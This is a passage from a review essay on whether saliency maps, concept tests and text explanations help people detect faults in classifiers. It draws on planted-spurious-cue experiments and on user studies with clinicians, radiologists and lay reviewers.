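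For the spurious cue, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each explanation map with an ideal one that marks only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08.

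With a more lenient ideal, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two that had done worst now did best. That ideal weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal, so the score partly compares the method with itself. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal this fault. That seems fair for most of them, but the scores of the two outliers depend heavily on which ideal is used.

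Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network that had learned its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so someone looking for bad labels would have seen nearly the same map either way.

For model contamination, they took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reset its layers to random values one by one, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned about telling classes apart, so a faithful map should change a great deal. The maps from several methods, including Guided Backprop and PatternNet, hardly changed.

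These methods work backwards from the output, layer by layer, and add up only positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues point to a proof by Sixt and colleagues that such calculations converge to a rank-1 matrix, which produces the same pattern whatever goes in at the top. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose that each layer turns two shares (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). If all the weight starts on the first feature, three layers give:

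(1, 0) → (2, 1) → (5, 4) → (14, 13)

If it all starts on the second feature, they give:

(0, 1) → (1, 2) → (4, 5) → (13, 14)

The opposite starting points gave almost the same results. With many more layers, the upper part of the network changes little about the map except its overall brightness.

To study test-time contamination, the researchers gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on other kinds of images. Some of the resulting maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, even though the two networks' pixel rankings were essentially uncorrelated for many of the methods. A person judging the maps by eye would miss that difference.

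They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog pictures with the model's outputs and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3, depending on the attribution method. For the model with the spurious background, they were 2, 2 and 3, and individual ratings varied more. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

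Participants rejected the model with mislabelled training data more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because its outputs were wrong. They also rejected the model with reset layers because of its outputs. Most people can see that a beagle is not a pug, so they could judge the outputs without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about. A doctor can judge a model's outputs this way only when the right diagnosis is already apparent.

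### Trend-based tests of the methods

An auditor who wants to find a fault first needs an explanation method that represents the model faithfully. The usual check is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* that this check can fail. In one example, a network predicted with complete confidence that a piece of code had a security flaw. Deleting the 20% of words that either of two explanation methods ranked highest lowered its confidence by about 72 percentage points, but deleting words at random lowered it by 88.

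A random choice can't be the better explanation. He and colleagues suspect that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that the model reacts to this unfamiliarity as well as to the lost evidence. On one set of small photographs, a detector flagged 10% of the original images as unfamiliar and 64% of those with deleted features.

They instead create a gradual change and check whether the explanations follow it. In the first of three tests, they train the model to give a chosen output whenever a small white square appears, and save copies of the model along the way. As the model comes to rely on the square, the explanations should increasingly mark it. The second test keeps the model fixed and reveals the square bit by bit. The third checks whether explanations change quickly while the model is learning quickly and settle down when the model does, without using a planted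 cue. Each test yields a correlation between the two trends, where 1 means they rise and fall together.

A method can do well on one test and badly on another. In the paper's illustrations, a plain gradient map scored 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, did well on all three image datasets, as did SG-SQ-IG, a smoothed variant. LIME and a version of SHAP became less faithful as the images became more complex.

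He and colleagues then tried these methods on a planted fault. They trained a network on planes in front of coasts and cats in bedrooms. It classified backgrounds alone with 90.10% accuracy and animals or planes alone with 58.45%. The SG-SQ-IG map had a similarity of 0.81 to a map marking only the background. The Integrated Gradients map had a similarity of 0.25 because it also marked the plane.

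The researchers count this as a success for SG-SQ-IG, but the ideal map may be too strict a standard. When they put cats on coasts and planes in bedrooms, the network's output followed the background only 64.55% of the time. The network evidently used the objects too, so a map that marks both object and background isn't necessarily wrong. Even when researchers plant a fault in the data, they don't know exactly what the model learned from it.

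### When nobody knows the cue

In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations could alert an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays.

The researchers used hand X-rays, which a model sorts into five stages of bone development, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each task they added a cue to one class of training images, which for the hand X-rays was the pre-puberty class. The cue was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, while the researchers treat the blur as non-visible.

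Adding a cue to the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so the researchers checked whether each model did by computing a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the model didn't assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the fraction that the model then moved to that class. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

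The invented pneumonia model would score 1 for the portable scanner. The patients it classes as "no pneumonia" all have a fixed scan and no opacity, and changing only the scanner raises the model's output for them from −1 or −0.8 to 1 or 1.2. Fever would score 0. But lung opacity would also score 1, because adding an opacity raises the output for the same patients to 0.5 or 0.7. The score measures how strongly a feature drives the output, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether the feature is spurious takes expertise in the subject.

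They then compared explanations of spurious and normal models in three ways. The known-signal measure scores how closely a spurious model's explanation of an image with the cue matches an ideal one that marks only the cue, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure scores how similar the two models' explanations are on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's explanations would look normal to someone who saw only those images.

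The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of images with the cue. In a variant, the researchers compare the normal model's explanation with the ideal explanation for the spurious model. High values are bad in both versions because the normal model ignores the cue. The table gives SSIM results for bone development and uses the variant of the false-alarm measure. The researchers read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

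| Method | Known signal, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was present and the model relied on it, but they did poorly on the blur. An appendix to the paper gives much higher figures, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same blur comparison, so exactly how poorly they did is uncertain.

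The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown cue, but only Guided Backprop has the high value that would directly support this. For the other three, the faulty model's maps looked rather different from the normal model's. That difference still might not help the engineer, who has no normal model to compare against and couldn't tell from the map alone that a tag was responsible. Two sound models may also produce different maps, and it is hard to conclude much from 0.37 without measuring how much those maps differ.

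The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", which the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts a radiologist would think of, the spurious and normal models looked alike. A related method finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

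Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output. If the engineer chooses an X-ray with a tag, the list consists mostly of tagged X-rays, which could reveal the fault. But those images also belong to the right class, and a common quality measure for such lists gives higher scores when they do. Scores on this measure improved for the faulty models, which could have given the engineer unwarranted confidence in them.

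### False alarms

The last column of the table covers models that ignore the tag. Their maps should not mark it, but their similarity to a map that marks only the tag was between 0.46 and 0.61, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for dog breeds. Attribution methods can therefore highlight a suspicious feature that a sound model doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a gradient may not show what a network uses to separate the classes, which might explain some of this. TCAV was less prone to the problem.

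If a hospital replaced the invented model with one that ignores the scanner, a saliency map could still highlight the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of patient A's film. A doctor who took this as proof of a faulty model would be blaming a sound model for a fault in the explanation method.

The share of suspicious maps that come from faulty models also depends on how common the fault is. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 rely on a tag, and maps look suspicious for 9 of those 10 and for 45 of the 90 sound models. Only 9 of the 54 models with suspicious maps, or one in six, have the fault. These figures are invented because the study measured how similar images were, not how often a reviewer would raise an alarm. A suspicious explanation is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it can't establish a model error without further evidence.

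### Reviewers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models for deployment on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious cues. They showed participants SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's outputs. The table gives the median ratings.

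| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. Explanations may still have had some effect. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a 3, compared with 4 for the normal model and 4 for the spurious one in the control condition. But a 3 means undecided, and an undecided reviewer might well let the model through.

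With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model. The warning also lowered that group's median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so the gap between the two models stayed at one point. The warning changed neither median in the SmoothGrad group. Whether clinicians do better with a biased medical model is a separate question, since they can also use the patient's record.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

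More recent methods aim to put the cause into words. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, describe FaithTrace, which chooses phrases according to their effect on an image classifier:

influence of a phrase = s(z + εv) − s(z)

Here z is the classifier's internal description of the image, s is its score for the predicted class, v is the direction that would make z match the phrase better, and ε is a small step. If a step towards "wetland habitat" raises the score for a heron, the phrase has a positive influence. FaithTrace ranks 130 candidate phrases and shows the most influential ones.

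The researchers tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. One image showed a jay that a classifier had labelled as a little blue heron. Two older methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would suit almost any bird. FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat", and most of the training images of little blue herons show wetlands. This explanation did not justify the label, but it pointed to a likely cause of the error, much as "portable scanner" does for patient A.

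FaithTrace also did better on the numerical tests. For one widely used classifier, 0.7% of its top three phrases had a negative influence, compared with 18.3% for the next best method. This is unsurprising because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. A language model wrote 100 of the 130 candidate phrases from the name of the predicted class alone, so "wetland habitat" could have been on the list whatever the photograph showed. The diagnosis is plausible, but confirming it would require replacing the wetland with another background to see whether the output changed, which Yamauchi and colleagues did not do.

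A planted-fault test on sound recordings gives better evidence that explanations can reveal a cue nobody named in advance. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Their software finds the moments that matter most to a classifier's output and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model searches for descriptions that recur within a class. A recurring concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

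The classifiers learned four of the five planted cues. The clearest case was a classifier for liquid sounds trained on recordings with women speaking, whose average recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the speech was absent. The software named three of the four cues, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only "Continuous Sound", so an auditor would have to follow up by listening.

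The software didn't name any planted cue for the classifiers trained on clean recordings, but those recordings didn't contain the cues. Only one pair, dogs and clocks, tests a cue that is present but that the classifier hasn't learned to rely on, and there the software correctly left clocks out. This is a much smaller test of false alarms than the one in 2022. The lists also included mistakes, such as "Explosion" for a burst of applause, which would take up an auditor's time.

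Two other approaches rely less on a person's guess. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface cues in text classifiers and screens them on examples where the cue is present but suggests the wrong label. If the classifier gives that label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, *UNMASK* tests the cue further. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds spurious cues automatically by mapping the relations between concepts inside an image classifier. Its examples include freight cars and hummingbirds.

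An audit can also fail because the reviewer examines a case without the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images and then explained an output for an image without it, so methods that analyse only the new image couldn't highlight the patch. Tracing the output back to regions of the training images did reveal it, but this requires access to the training data, which a hospital that buys a model may not have.

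Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into many separate features. According to a summary in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise with simple spurious features and corrupted data but often fail on data unlike the training set.

The older negative results still hold for a reviewer who looks at one saliency map at a time and doesn't know what to look for. The audio study shows that they don't apply to every method. Its software succeeded by pooling explanations from 30 recordings per class, and its cues were sounds with common names. A cue like the background blur is harder, and the vague result for wind suggests that such cues are still difficult.

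### Proper evidence and a wrong output

In all these tests, an explanation succeeds if it points to something the model shouldn't be using. The model used nothing like that for patient B, because its output came from the opacity.

A test of reliance would flag the opacity, which has a spurious score of 1, the same as the scanner. *UNMASK*'s screening rule would also flag it if applied here, since patients with an opacity but no pneumonia still get the output "pneumonia". A radiologist would rightly dismiss both results, because an opacity is proper evidence and a model that ignored it would be worse.

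The error might have come from the training data if doctors had labelled other patients with heart failure as having pneumonia. There is little reason to expect an explanation to show this, since the maps for mislabelled images in the 2020 experiment looked almost the same as those for correctly labelled ones. "Lung opacity" would be a faithful explanation with or without the bad labels.

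## Do experts notice when an explanation supports a wrong output?

The people who rated dog-breed models could rely only on what was on the screen. Clinicians also have medical training and the patient's record. Regulatory guidance has called for medical models to include explanations so that clinicians can catch the models' errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations have this effect in a randomized trial with 457 clinicians.

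### A biased model and a heatmap over the bones

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Patient B's doctor faces the same choice between pneumonia and heart failure.

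Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants also saw image explanations; 226 did, and 231 saw only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented the result as a prediction of pneumonia. Its saliency heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient in the published example did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

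The explanation in that example succeeded by the standard of the planted-fault experiments, because it pointed to what the model was using. The table shows the accuracy of the clinicians' diagnoses. The figures in the last column are approximate because each is the baseline plus the change.

| Support | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
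| No AI | – | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

Explaining the biased model improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. No effect, some harm and a useful benefit are all consistent with this result. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI. Explanations also added 1.5 points for the standard model, so there is little sign that clinicians gained anything extra from seeing the biased model's fault.

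Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show where clinicians went wrong. They may have overlooked the highlighted bones, noticed them without realising that they stood for age, or understood this and followed the prediction anyway. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap makes this hard because it shows a place on the film but not which property of that place mattered. Age is also a less clear-cut cue than patient A's scanner. Older people get pneumonia more often, so a clinician who read the heatmap correctly might still have given the prediction some weight.

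The trial used written cases, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. The trial is good evidence that an image explanation doesn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model they have just started using. It doesn't show whether an explanation in words would have worked better.

### When the explanation is a sentence

Kayser and colleagues compared text explanations with saliency maps. Their study was aimed at people trained to read chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists, and the 85 participants were medical students and doctors. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's suggested finding, 20 with the finding and a saliency map, 20 with the finding and a sentence or two of text, and 20 with all three. A single classifier made all the suggestions, though participants believed they were using four different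 models. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time.

The radiologists rated the factual correctness of the map, the text and the combination separately for the study's four types of explanation (revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing). A sentence is more specific than a map and can be right or wrong in more ways, so the researchers didn't treat equal scores for the two as equivalent. Explanations of wrong suggestions generally contained much less correct information than explanations of correct ones, so a "misleading" text is correct only by comparison with the others.

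Averaged over all cases, the four displays made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, as with Patient B's "lung opacity", people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.

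Text made people more likely to accept suggestions in general. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. This helped when a right suggestion came with a poor explanation. People with text were then 6.6 points more accurate than people with a map, because a poor sentence put them off less than a poor map did.

With maps, the quality of the explanation mattered more. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a bad map accompanied a right one. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, showing the map and text together improved accuracy over no explanation. The paper reports this gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another.

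Nearly 78% of participants ranked the text-only display first or second, although they did worst with it when the model was wrong. On average, they also thought the model was 17% less accurate with maps than with text, though the model was the same. A hospital that asked its doctors which explanations they found useful would have chosen the text-only format. Haste doesn't obviously explain the poor performance, since participants spent 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with text and 36.0 seconds on one without any explanation.

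The 10.1% figure is less certain than the overall pattern. The main text gives it a p-value below 0.05 but leaves the results adjusted for multiple testing to an appendix. The study also used the generator's explanations unedited, so the images for which it wrote good text supporting a wrong suggestion may have been unusual in other ways. The study doesn't show how specialist radiologists would have reacted.

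### Studies that vary the explanation separately from the advice

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) asked 136 participants to name the species of birds in photographs. Participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong explanations for both right and wrong AI advice. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 83.84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 38.99%.

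Each participant named 12 birds, saw the AI's answer and explanation for each, and then answered again. This order makes it possible to see who started with the right answer and gave it up. The researchers measured this as:

self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

The explanation was either a sentence or three similar photographs from the training data. Morrison and colleagues called it "correct" if it matched the species the AI named, even if the picture showed a different species. If the AI misidentified a bird, a correct explanation could therefore be three photographs of the species it had wrongly named.

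Experts kept their own right answer 29% of the time (a self-reliance of 0.29) when the photographs consistently supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 57% when the photographs didn't fit it. The experts did react to the explanations, but consistent support for the wrong answer made them less likely to trust their own.

Help from the mismatched photographs may explain some of that gap. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, while all three of its example photographs showed Tennessee warblers. By the study's definition, this explanation is incorrect, even though it shows the right species. It may also have been faithful, because the software picked the photographs by comparing features the model had extracted from each image.

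For explanations written as sentences, neither correctness nor the choice between "definitely" and "might be" made a significant difference to the experts' self-reliance. This fits the X-ray study, where explanation quality had a weaker effect for text than for images. With both kinds of explanation, experts still kept their right answers more often than non-experts, so knowledge of the subject gave them some protection. However, the four combinations used different photographs, and some may have been harder than others.

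Wrong explanations can also do harm when the advice is right. In *Don’t Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people without special training to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. The advice was always correct, but the explanations, written by GPT-4o, either described the right style accurately or attributed features of the other styles to it. The researchers made sure that participants couldn't spot the false explanations just by looking at the picture. Afterwards, participants classified more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

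| Support, 40 people each | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without support | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.83% | 51.25% | 57.20% |
| Advice only | 87.92% | 65.42% | 62.38% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.50% | 72.50% | 60.00% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.04% | 63.33% | 54.58% |

In the test without support, the group with incorrect explanations scored only slightly below the group with advice alone, and the difference wasn't significant. The group with incorrect explanations also scored 11.2 points higher than it had before the study. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own.

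The evidence is better for what people wrongly learned. People given incorrect explanations got better at naming a style, but they described what defines the styles significantly worse than people given advice alone. Their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of people given correct explanations. A language model scored the descriptions, and its agreement with two human raters was good but not perfect.

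A model that is usually right could affect a trainee doctor in the same way. If its explanations are false, the trainee may learn bad reasons along with good diagnoses, which would make it harder to recognize a wrong diagnosis later. The study didn't test that last step, because none of its advice was wrong.

There have been few earlier experiments of this kind. One that Spitzer and colleagues review used logic puzzles and found that explanations that didn't fit the advice misled people. Another used cases from law and criminal justice and found that incorrect explanations can affect people's trust in the AI.

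*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a small clinical test that included explanations meant to look wrong. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses. In the main part of the study, which covered 40 cases, their average error fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with a recommended dose, and to 0.89 when the system also explained the dose, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. Their confidence rose more steadily, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale. It also rose among the senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

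For ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that the features no longer matched their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after noticing that an explanation was nonsense could have scored lower. The paper's text gives no figures for this test, and the researchers didn't make the recommended doses wrong, so the test provides little evidence about whether clinicians can detect a model error.

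### Better decisions without better detection

An explanation can improve average accuracy without helping anyone recognise a wrong output. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to decide whether an asking price was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and they chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation.

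Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515). The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is right:

change in accuracy = share of right advice × change in following it + share of wrong advice × change in overriding it

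= 0.75 × 4.7 + 0.25 × (−2.3) = 2.9 percentage points

Mishra and colleagues conclude that people simply agreed with the AI more often, although that total alone would suggest that the explanations worked. If the advice had been right only 25% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about half a point. A biased model can be that unreliable for some patients even when its overall record is good. For patients like A, whom the invented model always gets wrong, more agreement can only do harm.

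The experiment also tested the effect of showing people separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people were more willing to accept the overall advice, even though the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree didn't change people's decisions. Across all listings, showing the separate assessments reduced the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

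Patient B's doctor could make this mistake. The film shows an opacity and the chart records a fever, so a system that assessed each separately might report that both point to pneumonia. The agreement would look like independent confirmation, but neither assessment would include the heart.

The car buyers were not experts, and the study excluded professional dealers and appraisers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's best guess with little or no reasoning (the standard format), a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

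Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard format. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning improved accuracy by helping radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, counting only the first diagnosis for the list.

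| Format | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.0% | 30.6% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| List of five | 63.3% | 80.0% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| Step by step | No cases | 30.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning matched its diagnosis about as often as those who saw the standard format. The step-by-step format seems better at exposing errors only when compared with the list of five. Its advantage over the standard format came from cases in which the model was right, and from the model being right more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The radiologists accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with incorrect step-by-step explanations. They may have missed the mistakes in the reasoning,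 or noticed them and reached the same diagnosis from the scan.

When the researchers adjusted for the differences in GPT-4's accuracy, the step-by-step format still did better. It had no significant advantage when they analysed only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, but this also removed the cases in which the choice of format was likely to matter most.

The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four cases for the step-by-step format, five for the standard format and seven for the list. They also count every match with the AI's diagnosis as following the AI, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake without help. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering others. That is plausible, but the list was wrong on different cases from the other formats, and those cases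 may have been harder.

These radiologists rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats, so experts can notice errors. But the study doesn't show that they noticed errors any better after reading the model's reasoning than after seeing the diagnosis with little explanation.

### Does the explanation let the reader check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose software reports that 91 is not a prime number. If the explanation is "7 × 13", the reader can check the answer by multiplying. The explanation "most numbers of this size are not prime" is also true, but the reader still has to take the answer on trust.

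Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. These results are what one would expect if most explanations don't let readers check the answer.

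An expert can check an explanation without checking the answer it supports. Patient B's radiologist, for example, can confirm the opacity on the film even though the output is wrong.

This difference explains much of what happened in the experiments. In the X-ray study, the texts that most increased agreement with wrong suggestions had comparatively correct content, which a careful reader could have confirmed. A used-car buyer can confirm that a car has low mileage without learning whether its price is fair. The false explanations of architecture described features that participants could see in the picture, so looking again gave them no reason to doubt.

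The trial by Jabbour and colleagues also fits Fok and Weld's argument, though less neatly. A heatmap over the bones doesn't help anyone establish whether a patient has pneumonia, so by that argument it should bring no benefit. But a clinician could in principle have seen from the heatmap that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, and ignored the prediction. The explanation would then have been useful for discrediting the output, even though it couldn't verify it. The results don't suggest that many clinicians did this, but they don't show that better training or a clearer display would fail.

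The radiologists' results count more strongly against the hope that checkable explanations will be enough. Radiologists are well placed to check the claims about the scan in step-by-step reasoning, but when the diagnosis was wrong, they did no visibly better with it than with the standard format. The bird experts could also compare the photographs they were given with the bird in front of them, yet three consistent photographs of the wrong species led most of them to change a right answer. Even when an explanation gives people a way to check the answer, they may not use it, or may not use it well.

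However, Spitzer and colleagues, in their review for the architecture study, describe 2023 work by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. People accept an answer when checking it takes too much effort, so an explanation changes what they do only if it makes checking easier. This supports Fok and Weld, and it also suggests why an explanation that a reader could check in principle might make no difference to a busy doctor.

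Mishra and colleagues mention another exception, an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Readers can detect a contradiction without knowing the right answer. Combining maps with text may have helped in the X-ray study for a similar reason, because the map shows where to look for what the text describes. Kayser and colleagues didn't test whether people used the map this way.

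The verifiability argument becomes circular if researchers judge whether an explanation made an answer easier to check by whether it helped. A fair test would first measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, then see whether the explanations that save the most time also prevent the most errors. The clinical studies described here varied the format or content of the explanation and measured what people decided, but they didn't set out to run this test.

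Another way to get people to check a model's advice is to make accepting it harder. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which this approach, called "cognitive forcing", reduced over-reliance but required more effort from people. For patient B, the extra effort would help only if the doctor used it to check the heart instead of looking at the opacity again.

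## What does an expert's veto establish?

*Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) proposes a framework for collecting experts' objections to results. A domain expert and a novice read the same counterfactual explanation, and each accepts or rejects it. Their answers put the explanation into one of four cases.

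| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice accepts** | Generalized: the system records a positive evaluation. | Invalid: the expert vetoes the explanation, and the system provides a revised one. |
| **Novice rejects** | Specialized: the explanation needs knowledge the novice lacks, so the system offers to teach it. | False: the system records a negative evaluation, and developers examine and reform the explanation method. |

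In the design Suffian and colleagues propose, anyone who disagrees with an explanation can try an interactive tool before giving a final answer. One tool teaches the terms and facts behind the explanation. Another lets people change the model's inputs and see how the output changes. Suffian and colleagues report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how often each case would arise or whether the responses would help.

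### A new explanation for a wrong output

In the example for the "invalid" case, the model gives a wrong output that favours the novice, who therefore has no reason to complain. The expert considers the output biased or misclassified and vetoes it. Under the framework, "a revised explanation will be provided", which does not correct the output.

A novice might accept patient A's counterfactual, the fixed scanner, while a doctor might veto it as irrelevant to A's illness. Revising the explanation would leave A's score at 1.2. It could also make the explanation worse, because every true counterfactual for A has to change the scanner, so one that left the scanner out to satisfy the doctor would be false.

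Suffian and colleagues recognise in the "false" case that a biased model can force an explanation method to explain wrong predictions. They still propose reforming the explanation method, and none of the four cases leads to repairing the model.

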